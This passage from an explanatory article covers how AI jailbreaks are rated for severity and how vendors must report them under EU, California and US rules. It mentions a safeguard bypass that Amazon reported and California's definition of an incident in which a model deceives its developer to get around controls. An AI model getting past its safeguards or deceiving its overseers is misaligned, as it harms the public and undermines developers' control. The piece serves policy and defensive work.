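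### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about whether the bypass was serious, and there was no accepted way to settle that. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale uses four scores to assign one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

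| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

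Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring anything else.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library used by a vast number of programs, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

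By this reasoning, the results in Amazon's report would rate CJS-0, since weaker models could match them. But the government could have accepted the scale and disputed the rating by arguing that the bypass might unlock more than Amazon had tried. The scale helps by giving both sides the same questions to answer, but somebody still has to measure the capability gain, and a vendor measuring its own model has an interest in a low number.

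Because the baseline moves, when one company releases a model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of similar models become less severe on the scale, since attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The lower rating accurately reflects what each jailbreak adds. But if every company reasons this way, each can treat its own jailbreaks as minor because attackers can get the same help from the other companies' models.

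Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. A jailbreak reported in confidence can score zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once it is public. Publication makes no difference to the rating if the jailbreak provides no capability gain, and very little if it was so obvious that it already had the full discoverability score. The effect is greatest for a powerful jailbreak that took months to find, which is also when keeping it confidential protects people most.

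This creates a perverse incentive to publish if vendors use the rating to decide what to fix first, as Anthropic proposes to do. A jailbreak that its finder keeps quiet gets a lower rating, and perhaps a slower fix, than one that is published. A vendor could avoid this by rating each jailbreak as if its planned publication date had already arrived. That would also make sense technically, because the fix has to be ready for the conditions on that date.

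The draft sets no response times for its levels. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections for the most severe class immediately after it confirms the severity, but it sets no deadline for doing so. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the promise would cover very few reports. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal of November 2026, which Ferreira compares to the standard severity scores for software flaws, uses similar criteria, and neither scale covers prompt injection.

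### What vendors must report in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets the shortest deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer that ignores these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

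Mandatory reporting under the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own account doesn't meet that test. Under today's rules, Microsoft could therefore have spent five months repairing EchoLeak without telling any authority, since it found no affected customers. Article 15 lets anyone, including an outside finder, report an unexploited flaw voluntarily.

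Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents on the same 24-hour and 72-hour schedule, with a final report a month after the 72-hour notice. Severe incidents include those that could let someone insert malicious code into a product. If the rules had been in force and had covered Cline, the theft of its release credentials in early 2026 would probably have qualified even before the thief used them.

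The Act covers products such as apps, browsers and coding agents, and the remote processing they need to work. A chatbot that people use only through a website is harder to classify, because the Act generally leaves stand-alone online services to other EU rules. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get an assistant to give forbidden help has misused the vendor's system, but it's debatable whether that counts as exploiting a vulnerability under the Act.

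If attacks begin during an embargo, the manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The warning does not have to explain the attack, but it will usually make the flaw's existence public.

The EU's AI Act starts from harm. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two sets of duties apply:

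- *High-risk systems.* Under Article 73, providers of systems used for purposes such as hiring or medical care must tell the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so vendors should check which date now applies.
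- *The most capable general-purpose models.* Under Article 55, their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, turns this into limits of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

The second duty matters more for ordinary assistants, few of which are high-risk systems. Neither duty applies to a flaw that hasn't led to an incident.

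### California and the federal order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train very large models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition covers only four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is the only one that requires no injury or damage. It occurs when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe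 materially more likely. A newly found jailbreak or prompt injection meets none of these conditions by itself. Members of the public can also use the state's reporting channel.

The federal order of 2 June 2026 does not require anyone to report anything. It directs the Treasury to form a clearing house "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearing house is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check what participants find, and help distribute patches.

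| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who is told | Does an unexploited flaw count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploiting a flaw, or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National security team and ENISA; affected users | No, except for voluntary reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | No |
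| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority | No |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing | None | The clearing house, voluntarily | Yes, if it is a software flaw |

Based on the public facts, none of these rules would have required Anthropic to report Amazon's bypass, even if all of them had been in force that June. The Cyber Resilience Act might have required a report if there had been reliable evidence that a hostile group had used the bypass.

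One weakness of the European trigger is that it depends on what the vendor knows. After Wiz reported a flaw, GitHub searched its records and confirmed that nobody had exploited it. A vendor that doesn't search may never learn of an attack, and so may never have to report one. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring vendors to search their records whenever they receive a credible report of a flaw.

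Requiring vendors to report every serious flaw, exploited or not, would be simpler. Authorities could then see how long repairs take and warn the public about slow ones, but they would also hold a large collection of unfixed flaws. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that even under the narrower European duty, spies or thieves might use the reports before vendors fixed the flaws. The danger is somewhat greater for assistants, since the description of a jailbreak may be all an attacker needs.

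### Gold Eagle and reports about jailbreaks

The US government announced the clearing house as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. According to the White House (2026), it was already taking in flaws from several industries and ranking them by urgency. It also aims to stop participants from duplicating each other's software scans.

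Gold Eagle could handle an ordinary bug in a coding agent or in a library that several assistants share. But its stated job is to deal with software vulnerabilities and patches, so it isn't an obvious place to send a jailbreak. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing, but the promise has no deadline and doesn't bind other companies.

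CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for handling jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and base the response on that rating. This would have helped in June, because officials, rather than Anthropic, would have made the comparison with weaker models, and they would have made it before the order.

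CNAS would also have the two agencies authorise public disclosure, which is the weakest part of the plan. An agency that gathers intelligence may prefer to keep a working jailbreak secret, and a finder who needs its permission is in much the same position as one who needs the vendor's. An agency could instead have a fixed period to object, after which the finder could publish.

Governments can also press vendors to treat researchers better. *Policy Pulse* reports that on 15 July agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan jointly advised software makers to acknowledge reports within two to three business days, promise good-faith researchers a safe harbour, and drop NDA terms that permanently silence them. The advice isn't binding and concerns software flaws, but if it were applied to jailbreaks, it would rule out the permanent silence that Anthropic's biology bounty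 can impose even after a fix.
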